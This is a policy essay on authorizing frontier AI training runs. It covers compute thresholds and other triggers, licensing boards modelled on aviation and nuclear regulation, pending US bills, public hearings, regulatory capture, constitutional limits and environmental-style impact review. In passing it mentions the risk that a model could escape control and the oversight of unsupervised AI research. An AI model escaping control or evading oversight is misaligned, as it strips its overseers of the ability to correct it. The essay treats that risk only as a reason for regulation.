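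The filter depends on the developer's own records. Estimates marked "likely" in Epoch AI's *AI Models* database have a margin of a factor of ten either way. For the example run, that margin would give a range of 8.6×10^25 to 8.6×10^27, so a regulator relying on outside estimates could not be sure the run had passed 10^26.

A fixed threshold also becomes outdated, because more ordinary models pass it as companies buy more chips. The EU's threshold dates from 2023. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models were about to exceed it and that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Even specialists lose track of how large training runs have become. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) placed 10^26 above the frontier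 in March 2025, a month after xAI released Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimates at 4.6×10^26.

Better algorithms cause the opposite problem by letting dangerous models stay below the line. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A developer could therefore match the example run's model with less than 10^26 operations after about two years at the slow end of that range, or about six months at the fast end. If the trend continued until one consumer graphics chip was enough to train a dangerous model, governments could no longer regulate through compute.

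These estimates may exaggerate the gains for small runs. Researchers usually treat capability as algorithm quality multiplied by compute, and credit algorithms with any improvement that extra compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) draws on work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that this formula is wrong because algorithmic progress has mostly favoured large runs. In an extreme alternative, better algorithms help only until their quality matches the compute available. With 10 units of compute, raising quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it to 20 adds nothing more. A threshold would then erode much more slowly. But the paper also suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because their employers kept scaling up. If so, a law that made large runs difficult could push research towards small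 ones and speed up the erosion.

Training compute also leaves out inference, the computing used to run a finished model. A model can often solve harder problems with more time, yet *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the existing threshold regimes it compared attaches a duty to inference. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". That criticism is too harsh for a filter that officials can adjust, but fair for a number that a legislature writes into a statute and does not update.

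### Other triggers

A law could instead require permission based on what a model can do, who is training it, or what the developer will use it for.

| Trigger | When officials can check it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Before training, from the plan | Small models with dangerous skills |
| Capability | At a checkpoint or later | Skills that appear after the last test |
| Developer's size | Before training, from the accounts | Runs by small or new companies |
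| Use in AI research | When the developer declares its plans, or once the use begins | Models that are dangerous for other reasons |

Capability is closest to what people are worried about, but nobody can test a model before it is trained. A law could instead base the decision on the developer's previous model. If that model could already find software flaws on its own, any larger successor would need permission. This rule would miss a company's first frontier model and any unexpected jump in ability.

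The developer's size is much easier to establish. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, an amount that would be obvious in its accounts. California already applies its heaviest duties only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A size trigger also covers experiments, distillation and continuous training without any need to define a run. On its own, though, it would require a large company to seek permission for trivial models and would miss a smaller company that trained a powerful model, as DeepSeek did. It is better suited to duties that apply to a whole company, such as security and audits, than to permission for a particular run.

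Use in AI research matters because a model that speeds up AI development can make every later decision more urgent. A simple version of this trigger would no longer distinguish between frontier developers, since they all use models to write code. The law would need a narrower trigger, such as a plan for the model to design and run experiments without a person reviewing each one. Regulators have little practice with this. *Beyond Training* cites an analysis by Pistillo that finds the AI Act covers models a developer uses internally, with narrow exceptions, but nobody has worked out how the Act's duties apply to running a model.

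Compute remains the best default, mainly because it is the only one of the four that both describes a particular run and lets officials check it before the run begins. The regulator should also be able to require approval for a smaller run when the developer's last model was dangerous or when the new model will do AI research largely unsupervised.

### How many runs a year

Kumar and Manning forecast how many released models would exceed each threshold by the end of each year. They projected the world's total AI computing, assumed that 30 to 40% of it would go to training released models, and divided that share between large and small models in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023. Subtracting each year's median total from the next year's gives a rough number of new models per year. The last row shows their separate forecast for a moving threshold, which covers any model within a factor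 of ten of the largest so far.

| Threshold | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| 10^26 operations | 17 | 23 | 34 |
| 10^27 operations | 2 | 8 | 17 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest | 15 | 16 | 15 |

For 10^26, the 90% interval for the total number of models released by the end of 2026 is wide, from 12 to 38. Epoch AI used a different method and got a similar answer for this year, with the total rising from about 10 to about 30. But it expects more than 200 by the start of 2030, or roughly 60 new models a year from 2027 on.

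Both forecasts date from spring 2025, and developers have disclosed too little since then to check them properly. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 operations, as the largest known run. The largest run of late 2026 would be near 5×10^27 at the fivefold annual growth Epoch reports. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the LessWrong forum, contains a lower guess of 1.3×10^27, probably for Anthropic's Mythos 5. If the lower figure is right, a threshold of 10^27 would have covered just a few runs this year, in line with the table.

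A board's caseload would differ from the forecasts because they cover the whole world and leave out unreleased models and later rounds of training. Suppose 12 of the 17 new models above 10^26 in 2026 are American, developers also train six prototypes they never release, and each of these 18 models later needs a second approval under the one-third rule. The board would then make 36 decisions. The definition of a run can therefore change the workload as much as the threshold does.

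A moving threshold would keep the caseload near 15, but year after year it would exempt models stronger than those the public had once insisted on judging. The LessWrong post predicts that the largest models of 2028 will take about 2×10^28 operations to train, which would put the threshold at 2×10^27. A developer could then repeat the example run without asking for approval. Even if algorithms improved only threefold a year, the resulting model would take nearly 8×10^27 operations to train with today's algorithms, more than any known run so far.

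## Approval by a licensing board

A licensing board is an appointed body that decides case by case whether to grant permission, refuse it or attach conditions to it. Governments already license aircraft, drugs and reactors this way, so a board would need less new design than other ways of authorizing a training run. Voters usually influence its decisions only indirectly, through the politicians who write the law and appoint the board. The public's share in the decision therefore depends on who sits on the board and who else can take part in its proceedings.

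### The application in *Certified Safe*

The most detailed design is *Certified Safe* (2024), which adapts the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) process for certifying new types of aircraft. It describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration, perhaps inside the Department of Energy. Developers would tell the agency how much training compute they intend to use while they are still planning a model. Any model planned to use more than 10^26 operations would go through the process, and the agency could also require this of a smaller model with an unusual design. In 2024, no existing model exceeded the compute threshold. Kumar and Manning's forecast implies that about 17 new models will exceed it this year.

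A certification board then takes over. Its members are independent machine-learning experts, the senior inspectors and officials assigned to the project, and any consultants the board asks for. The board decides how closely to examine the plan, giving more scrutiny to inexperienced developers and novel designs. The developer must submit a Training Authorization Application with five parts. The last column shows what each part might contain for the example run. The test score in it is invented.

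| Part | What the developer supplies | For the example run |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Architecture, training data and planned uses | A model for text and code, sold through a website and to businesses |
| Timeline | The operations planned for each stage | 8.6×10^26 operations over 100 days, divided between pretraining and reinforcement learning |
| Checkpoint capability estimates | Predicted test scores at set points, each with a tolerance range | 30 to 45% on a test of cyberattack skill on day 40 |
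| Safety measures | Frequent tests, and precautions that would also cope with a somewhat stronger model than expected | A test network with no route to the internet |
| Security measures | Protection for every site that trains or stores the model | Data centres able to withstand an attack by a foreign state |

The checkpoint estimates matter most, because they determine how strict the other precautions must be. Since the model does not exist yet, the board examines the developer's forecast and the reasoning behind it. Developers have a reason to forecast honestly, because overestimating the model's abilities means paying for unnecessary security, and underestimating them risks an interruption later.

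It is unclear whether developers can forecast well. The usual method starts from scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its compute and data, and then uses the predicted error to estimate test scores. *Certified Safe* concedes that this may miss abilities that appear suddenly. It also assumes that pretraining uses the vast majority of the compute, which is no longer a safe assumption now that developers do so much reinforcement learning. The design allows wide tolerance ranges for novel models, so a developer could submit ranges so wide that no result would fall outside them. The board would have to refuse such an application even though it contained no false statements.

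### Monitoring and the later gates

If the board is satisfied, the agency issues a Training Authorization that lists the approved compute, data centres and precautions. The developer cannot start the run without it, even if the agency does not respond.

Approval before training is provisional. At each checkpoint the developer tests the model and compares the results with its estimates. If the example run's model scores 70% on the cyberattack test on day 40, far above the predicted range, the developer must revise its later estimates and show why continuing is safe. If the new estimates point to a much stronger model, it must also tighten security. The board can halt the run if it would probably have refused the application had it known the test results. It can also halt the run in extreme cases, such as when a model matches the best in the world only a third of the way through training (day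 33 of the example run, after about 2.9×10^26 operations).

While training continues, the agency and the developer agree on the requirements for release and how to test whether the model meets them. Aircraft regulations are extremely specific. For instance, a two-engine airliner must have an available climb gradient of at least 1.2% from 400 feet upwards. The Airbus A380 had to meet 32 extra conditions because of its unusual design. *Certified Safe* suggests a low score on a benchmark of biased answers as a comparable requirement for AI, but it doesn't give a full list. There is also no agreed number for the risk that a model will help with a biological attack or escape control.

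After training, the developer runs the agreed tests. Officials with full access to the model repeat a sample of these tests, and can choose the sample without telling the developer. The board then decides whether to allow deployment and under what conditions. Any use outside those conditions is illegal, including use by the developer's own staff. After release, the agency can inspect the developer, and both the agency and the developer repeat tests as people find new ways to get more out of the model. The design also includes a power to recall a model.

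The rule on internal use would fill a gap in current regulation, but *Certified Safe* puts secret internal use first among its five main challenges. An inspector can fairly easily compare a website with a permit, but finding out what a company's researchers run on its own servers takes continuous access or a whistleblower. *Certified Safe* also accepts that a first version of the law might cover only release, and that approval before training could be added once theft of models becomes a larger concern.

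### Belfield's gradual route

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explains how a government could introduce preapproval in steps. Developers would first have to notify the government of planned frontier runs. Later they would submit a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the run is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear power plants already do this. Eventually, particular runs would need a regulator's approval, as rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments do. The regulator would approve a run only if it was confident that the risks were low. There would be a separate decision before the model was released.

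The European Union has taken the first step by requiring developers to notify the Commission when a model will pass its threshold. The largest legal change comes between the second step, which requires developers to file a safety case, and the third, which requires officials to accept it before training starts. Without that third requirement, a developer that has filed a safety case can start training even if it convinces no official. The second step would still be useful, because officials could learn to judge safety cases before their judgement decided whether training could start.

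Belfield also considers developers that never apply. Large data centres would send auditors anonymized reports on how customers used their chips. Auditors could send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to solve its puzzle in time might be in use for an undeclared run. Governments could bar developers who broke the rules from accumulating advanced chips. *Certified Safe* relies more on a run of this size being too expensive to hide easily. Either approach would probably catch a company repeating the example run in one American data centre, but a run divided among several countries would be harder to find.

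According to Belfield, the extra burden would be modest because developers already assess risks before committing so much money, and because only a few of them carry out frontier runs, once or twice a year. The first reason still holds, but the frequency is out of date, and a board could now face about 36 American decisions a year, as estimated earlier.

### Four bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None of the three would override stronger state laws. A fourth proposal would ban the most advanced systems.

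| Bill | Does it reach training? | What happens before release |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | No; approval comes before release | The regulator must approve the model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Yes, through general limits on development | The government tests the model and can block it |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No routine approval; the July version allowed emergency orders against training | Private verifiers assess it and the government can block it |
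| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes; it pauses advanced development | Depends on rules that officials have yet to write |

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime, but it would license a model's release rather than its training. They see it as formalizing what the Trump administration already does. Schiff and four other Democratic senators had complained about that process in a letter in August. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026), announcing the letter, described the administration's oversight as "unpredictable" and its standards for judging models as "opaque". A statute could correct both faults, but the regulator would still decide only after the developer had finished training.

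The SAFE AI Act goes further. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of it on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The discussion draft that followed would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as external use. It would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. Hashim and colleagues think a related power to require human oversight would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

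These limits would restrict training without requiring approval of each run. Suppose CAISI let developers at most triple the compute of their largest run each year. A developer whose largest run had used 3×10^26 operations could start the example run the following year without applying to anyone. Evaluators would have to catch a dangerous model after training.

The act's delayed start is a larger problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt work almost immediately, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in July 2027, the limits would start in January 2029. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI has reported, they would be about 11 times bigger by then.

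Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) dates the first version to 23 July. That version had sponsors from both parties, but Obernolte, the Republican who led it with Trahan, has not formally joined the new one. Under the July version, developers would publish transparency reports, and large developers would also disclose catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation per day. Computing for the example run costs $7.2 million a day, so a developer determined to finish could afford the fine for a single violation. An order to stop would be harder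 to ignore. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, notes that the July version let the Commerce Secretary suspend a developer's training in an emergency, which amounts to a veto.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538) would permanently ban superintelligent AI and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). It would also pause advanced development until review rules existed, so officials who disliked AI could prolong the pause by writing the rules slowly. The example run could not begin during the pause, and the rules would determine whether the public or anyone else would later decide on individual runs.

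### Where the public enters

Under *Certified Safe*, the public has no vote on any training run. People can comment on the general requirements, which helps regulators find omissions. Commenters on the 2022 export controls for advanced chips, for example, pointed out loopholes that officials addressed in new rules a year later. American agencies generally have to publish draft regulations and answer significant comments, but they don't have to do this before deciding on an individual licence. Commenters can't force a change in either case.

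Voters have some influence over the board as a whole because elected officials appoint its leaders. In the United States, the president would probably nominate them, subject to Senate confirmation. This influence is useful when a board has lost the public's confidence, but it is slow, because a voter who opposes one training run must wait for an election.

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority gives lay people votes on individual licence applications. Parliament created it in 1990, after years of dispute about research on human embryos. The health secretary appoints its members, and the chair, the deputy chair and at least half the membership must come from outside medicine and embryo research. A scientist who wants to experiment on human embryos needs a licence for each project, and each licence lasts up to three years. The authority has to be satisfied that the project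 is necessary or desirable for a purpose listed in the law, such as understanding infertility or serious disease, and that it needs to use embryos. No licence can let a researcher keep an embryo developing for more than 14 days.

In 2015 Kathy Niakan, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, applied to edit genes in embryos in order to study early development. A committee of the authority approved the project early in 2016, on condition that a research ethics committee agreed before any editing began. Besides the technical question, the committee had to decide whether the knowledge justified the use of embryos, and on that a lay member's opinion counts for as much as an embryologist's.

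The authority has also judged some questions too important to settle for the first time in a single licensing decision. When two research teams applied to put human genetic material into animal eggs, the authority delayed their applications and spent several months in 2007 consulting the public. Opinion was divided and depended heavily on whether people thought the work would lead to treatments. The authority decided that it could license such research and approved both projects in January 2008. Parliament put the permission into statute later that year. The consultation gave objectors a chance to influence the rule, but no vote on either project.

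A board for AI could borrow this division of work. If it had nine members, five of them lay, the four specialists would advise on whether the example run's checkpoint estimates were credible, and all nine would vote on whether the remaining danger was worth accepting. This would probably work less smoothly than it has for embryos, for two reasons. Parliament gave the authority a limit counted in days, and AI has no limit that is so simple to check. AI applicants are also much richer than embryology laboratories, which cannot spend $100 million on persuading lay members or the minister who appoints them. Lay membership also doesn't make a board representative, since a minister could choose five retired executives.

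### Public hearings on nuclear licences

Under the US Atomic Energy Act, anyone whose interests a reactor licence may affect can ask for a hearing to contest it. The case goes to an Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, usually made up of a lawyer and two technical experts. Opponents admitted to the case become parties, which lets them present evidence, see the other side's documents and appeal. Others may make a short statement, but the board does not treat it as evidence.

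To become a party, an opponent must show a personal stake and raise at least one specific dispute, backed by facts or expert opinion. Living within 50 miles of a power reactor has usually been enough to show a stake. In a hearing on the example run, a general complaint that AI is dangerous would not be specific enough. An opponent would need to argue, for example, that the tolerance range is too narrow because the developer based its estimate for day 40 on an earlier model with little reinforcement learning. Someone would have to read the application to find such a mistake, which raises the separate problem of secret material.

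Hearings can change whether a licence is granted. In 2012 a licensing board ruled that the company planning a third reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland was ineligible for a licence, because the French utility EDF owned all of it and the law bars foreign control. Groups opposed to the plant had raised the issue, which rested on a clear legal prohibition. Opponents have found it much harder to win technical arguments about safety. They must also pay for their own lawyers and experts, since Congress has barred the Nuclear Regulatory Commission from funding them. Opponents of a training run would need public money for lawyers and experts, as Arnstein's Philadelphia residents had.

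The 50-mile rule would not work for AI because it would admit the data centre's neighbours, whose immediate worries are noise, water and electricity, and exclude nearly everyone the finished model might harm. Admitting everyone at risk would let millions of people demand a hearing. One solution is a public advocate, a lawyer who has a budget and technical staff and whose job is to argue against each application. State governments already employ lawyers to represent consumers when electricity companies ask to raise prices.

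Courts are a last resort, but developers can use them more easily than the public can. A company that has lost a licence can point to a financial injury. A resident who fears a disaster generally has to show that the harm is personal and imminent, and a small risk shared by everybody will rarely qualify. Sending in comments does not secure the right to sue either. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court held that Texas could not challenge a licence for storing nuclear waste because it had not become a party to the commission's proceeding, even though it had commented. Congress would therefore need to specify who may join a hearing on a training run and who may appeal. Otherwise, far more lawsuits would challenge the board for being too strict than for being too lenient.

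### Does drug approval fit AI?

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist and historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell doubt that FDA-style approval suits frontier models. Their paper *An FDA for AI?* (2024) describes such approval as compulsory experiments combined with a licence that depends on the results. Drug regulators know what the product is, because a pill contains the same molecule after approval as before, but a model changes when a customer fine-tunes it or connects it to new tools. Drug trials also test for an effect that researchers have defined beforehand, whereas nobody knows the full range of harms an advanced model might cause, let alone their probabilities.

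Carpenter and Ezell add that a drug mainly harms those who take it, while damage from AI can spread to people who never used it. Responsibility is also divided among the companies that supply data, train the model, adapt it and deploy it. They think simply copying the FDA would be a mistake, but they do not reject approval altogether. They recommend that regulators experiment, learn from other kinds of AI rules and improve the tests.

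Some of these difficulties apply less to a training run than to a product. A single developer carries out the run, in data centres it can name and under a plan it has already written. The danger that harm will spread is also a reason to decide early, since no regulator can recall stolen weights. The lack of good tests is a more serious problem. A drug company asking to sell a medicine has results from people who have taken it, but a developer asking to start a run has only forecasts. The closest equivalent in drug regulation is permission to begin a trial. The FDA considers laboratory and animal data before a trial begins, and can halt the trial later. An AI board should likewise treat its first approval as permission to begin the run under monitoring, not as a finding that the model is safe.

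### Feasibility and concentration

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then both computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2023 that licensing was neither feasible nor effective. As training becomes cheaper, more people can build a model of any given ability, so the government must watch more and more computers to keep unlicensed developers out. A small group of licensed companies would control the technology. If thousands of products relied on the same few models, the products would share those models' flaws, and one failure could affect them all. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen the defences of whatever people might attack with AI.

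A licence cannot keep an ability scarce for long, since better algorithms keep lowering the compute it takes. But a licence can still affect who develops the ability first and with what precautions, and the delay can be used to build the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor want. A licence is also much easier to enforce at the frontier, where a company needs tens of thousands of scarce chips, than it would be for models that fit on a desktop computer.

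The effect on competition depends on the threshold. If an application costs $10 million to prepare, it adds about 1.4% to the $720 million cost of the example run, which will not deter anyone who can afford the run itself. The same application would double the cost of a $10 million run, so a low threshold would harm competition much more. Newcomers also face a disadvantage that more funding would not remove. *Certified Safe* has the board consider an applicant's experience with the process, and its estimates draw on earlier models. An established developer can provide both more easily. To compensate, the board could require more frequent checkpoint tests for a new company instead of rejecting its application.

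Feasibility also depends on the regulator's staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's markup of OpenAI's blueprint for federal law points out that the proposed test before release binds developers only as far as CAISI has the people and tools to keep up. It also suggests that with roughly five frontier developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. An agency has much to do even when private companies do the testing. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists some of the duties in the July act: licensing the verifiers, writing the rules for their reports, revising the thresholds, defining a "substantial modification" and reading every incident report.

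### Capture by the industry

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. Officials also depend on companies for information and may hope to work for them later. Because there are only about five frontier developers, a board's staff would deal with the same people every month.

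The FAA's record is more troubling than *Certified Safe* suggests. The paper praises the agency's process on the grounds that American commercial aviation has had only two deaths since 2010. That count leaves out the 346 people killed when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had certified the aircraft under the same kind of process, and had let Boeing employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Congressional investigators later found that Boeing had withheld important information about the flight-control software involved. Under the proposal, the AI regulator would secretly choose which experiments to repeat, which would make such concealment riskier, provided the regulator had enough specialists to repeat them.

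Companies can also influence the law before any board exists. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it would arguably make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder than it is now. Hashim's article is an opinion column, and in November Anthropic's chief executive publicly outlined stronger legislation, including a government power to block risky training. The episode still shows why outsiders should compare a company's public statements with the bills it drafts. It does not quite match Stigler's theory that companies want strict rules to exclude rivals, since a weak federal law can also be valuable to them.

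More than a dozen advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders in September to ask that the government, rather than AI companies, set binding standards. Their letter, published by ARI (2026), also demands compulsory independent audits. Both measures would help, but lobbying would shift to the officials who write the standards and choose the auditors. A private verifier with only five possible customers may lose a fifth of its income if one leaves, so it has reason not to be the strictest. The government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would not face that pressure.

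Lay members, published reasons and a funded public advocate would make capture easier to see, but they can't prevent it where the board and the public both rely on the developer for the facts. The risk of capture is therefore mainly a reason to give the board its own testers and access to the model. It is a weaker reason not to have a board, because without one the developer would decide alone.

### Constitutional limits in the United States

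Congress can almost certainly regulate frontier training as an economic activity. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act*, from the U.S. House of Representatives, describes itself as a law on frontier AI in interstate and foreign commerce, and a purchase of $720 million of computing easily fits that description. The harder questions concern free speech and who may hold federal power.

The First Amendment makes courts suspicious of any rule that requires official permission before someone speaks. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal appeals judges found that the government could not make a mathematician obtain a licence before publishing encryption source code. The court then withdrew the decision so it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. A developer could make a similar argument about a model's weights or answers. The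 argument looks weaker for training, in which a company adjusts numbers on its own computers and communicates with nobody. A licence to train may therefore be easier to defend than the MONITOR Act's licence to release. The training licence would be open to challenge, however, if the board refused a run because it disliked the opinions the model was likely to express.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a licensing body to decide quickly and to give the applicant prompt access to a judge. If a court treated training as speech, a default rule that let an application wait indefinitely would probably fail that test.

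Congress also has to give the board a standard to apply, but courts have accepted very loose ones. For decades they have allowed federal regulators to license broadcasters according to the "public interest", so a board with the same vague instruction would probably be lawful. Vague wording would bring lawsuits, though, because since 2024 judges have interpreted ambiguous statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agency. The private verifiers in the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills are probably acceptable if an official makes the final decision, because courts have long let private bodies assist a regulator that supervises them.

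The Appointments Clause places a tighter limit on public participation. People who hold a continuing federal post with significant authority are officers of the United States, and only the president, a court or the head of a department can appoint them. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that officers whom the Senate has not confirmed cannot make final decisions for the executive branch unless a confirmed superior can review them. Lay members like those on the British authority would therefore need Senate confirmation unless the Commerce Secretary could overrule the board. The court has also restricted Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal, so a president who wanted a run to go ahead could probably replace members who opposed it.

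## Impact review on the model of environmental law

An impact review requires someone to study a project's likely effects and publish the findings before officials decide whether to allow it. The best-known version comes from the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a 1970 US law that many other countries have imitated. The public gets information, a chance to comment and sometimes the ability to sue, but officials still make the decision. For an AI training run, a review could inform a licensing board's ruling or be the law's only requirement.

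### How a review works

1. A federal agency proposes to build, fund or approve something. If the effects may be significant, it must prepare an environmental impact statement. If it expects no significant effects, or isn't sure, it usually writes a shorter environmental assessment, and it can exempt routine kinds of action altogether.
2. The agency publishes a notice of intent and asks which effects and alternatives it should study. This step is called scoping.
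3. The agency writes a draft statement. Since 2023 it has been able to let the applicant write the draft under its supervision.
4. The public comments on the draft, traditionally for at least 45 days. In 2025 several agencies made this step optional.
5. The agency publishes a final statement, which normally answers the main comments.
6. The agency issues a record of decision, which gives its choice and its reasons.
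7. Opponents can sue. As Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* explains, judges generally look at the agency's own records and ask whether its analysis was unreasonable or unsupported. If it was, the agency may have to redo the study, and can then approve the same project again.

Finishing a review neither grants nor denies permission, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The leading case on this point concerned a ski resort that a company wanted to build in the 1980s in a national forest above the Methow Valley, in Washington State. The Forest Service studied five options, from no resort to one with 16 lifts. It expected the valley's mule deer herd to shrink by 15% at most, while state wildlife officials feared it would shrink by half. The agency decided to allow a 16-lift resort. Opponents sued because its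 impact statement contained neither a finished plan for protecting the deer nor an analysis of the worst case, and an appeals court agreed with them.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). It held that NEPA forbids "uninformed" action but not "unwise" action. The Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it had expected the loss of every deer. (Local opposition continued, and the resort was never built.) An AI agency working under the same rule could publish a statement estimating a one in 100 chance of catastrophe and approve the run a month later.

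The ruling also matters for unlikely disasters. Lexplug's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* notes that the government had already replaced its worst-case requirement with a standard based on credible scientific evidence. The newer rule still made agencies consider low-probability catastrophes if the evidence was credible. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) removed that rule along with all the other government-wide rules, and left each agency to its own procedures. A law on AI would have to restore the duty to consider such catastrophes, since they are the main reason to review a training run.

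### How long reviews take

According to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), the median environmental impact statement finished in 2024 took 2.2 years from the notice of intent, down from 3.6 years in 2019. The 2024 median is almost eight times as long as the example run. Of the 1,903 statements finished between 2010 and 2024, only 118 took a year or less, while 15 took between 13 and 14 years. The record of decision typically came almost three months after the statement. However, about 99% of federal reviews end with an assessment or an exemption instead of a full statement.

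In 2023 Congress gave agencies two years to complete a statement and one year to complete an assessment. Agencies completed 41% of the 2024 statements within two years, though many of those had begun before Congress set the deadline. If an agency is late, the applicant can ask a court to intervene, but the project is not approved automatically. *NEPA EIS Dashboard* (tbhochman, 2026) reports that since 2025 an applicant has also been able to pay 125% of the cost of the review to get a statement within a year.

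The courts have become more lenient towards agencies as well. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. A lower court had faulted the federal railway regulator for neglecting the effects of more drilling at one end of the line and more refining at the other. The Supreme Court disagreed by eight votes to none. ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* summarises the decision as holding that judges owe agencies substantial deference, and that an agency need not study projects separate in time and place from the one under review. The law firm Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* adds that a court can leave an approval in force while the agency repairs a flawed impact statement.

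Congress then restricted lawsuits directly. On 3 December 2026 President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which the House had passed by 249 votes to 176 (CBS News, *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*, 2026). The Senate's version limited the scope and length of reviews and the duration of lawsuits (Geman, *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*, 2026). Opponents of energy projects now have 150 days to sue, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026), instead of the usual six years (Congressional Research Service, *Environmental Reviews and the 118th Congress*).

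A period of 150 days still gives opponents time to stop a pipeline that takes years to build, but the example training run would be over in 100. Its opponents would need an emergency order within the first few weeks. The Supreme Court made such orders harder to get in *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), when it let the Navy continue sonar exercises without a full impact statement. Sankar (2026), in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*, argues that the duty to review becomes almost impossible to enforce without meaningful remedies in court. Sankar works for Earthjustice, which brings these lawsuits, and no court has yet tested the new law, but the argument seems right for something as fast as a training run. To make reviews enforceable, a legislature would have to forbid training until a short period for lawsuits had passed.

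### The Aarhus Convention

The Aarhus Convention is a 1998 treaty that binds the European Union and more than 40 countries, though not the United States. It turns parts of the same procedure into rights:

- **Information.** Anyone can ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason, and the authority normally has a month to reply.
- **Participation.** For power stations, large chemical works and other listed projects, people must be able to take part early, "when all options are open", and officials must take due account of what they say.
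- **Access to courts.** People with a sufficient interest, including environmental groups, can challenge the decision, and the cost must not be prohibitive.

Under the third right, England and Wales reduced the cost of suing. The treaty's compliance committee had criticised British legal costs, and in 2013 new court rules normally limited what losing claimants owed the other side to £5,000 for individuals and £10,000 for organisations. American claimants seldom have to pay the other side's lawyers, so their bigger obstacles are proving a personal stake in the case and paying their own lawyers.

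The convention would give people a right to information about a data centre's electricity and water use, but probably not about the cyberattack skills of a model trained there. Its rule on early participation would still be worth copying. In the example run, all options are open only until the developer has contracted for 100,000 chips, so a comment period after that would be too late.

### Reviewing the building or the model

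Environmental review already covers some of the data centres where developers train AI. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) generally applies to data centres on federal land, but usually not to those on private land that need no federal permit or money. A government-led programme to build AI would also trigger NEPA, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *So you want to ignore an environmental law*. In September 2026 an Interior Department appeals board suspended approval of the first data centre on federal land, in Nevada, because officials had relied on a review written for a solar power plant (Law360's *Interior Board Stays BLM Data Center Approval In Nevada*). Anthropic has asked the government to lease federal land for data centres and speed up their reviews.

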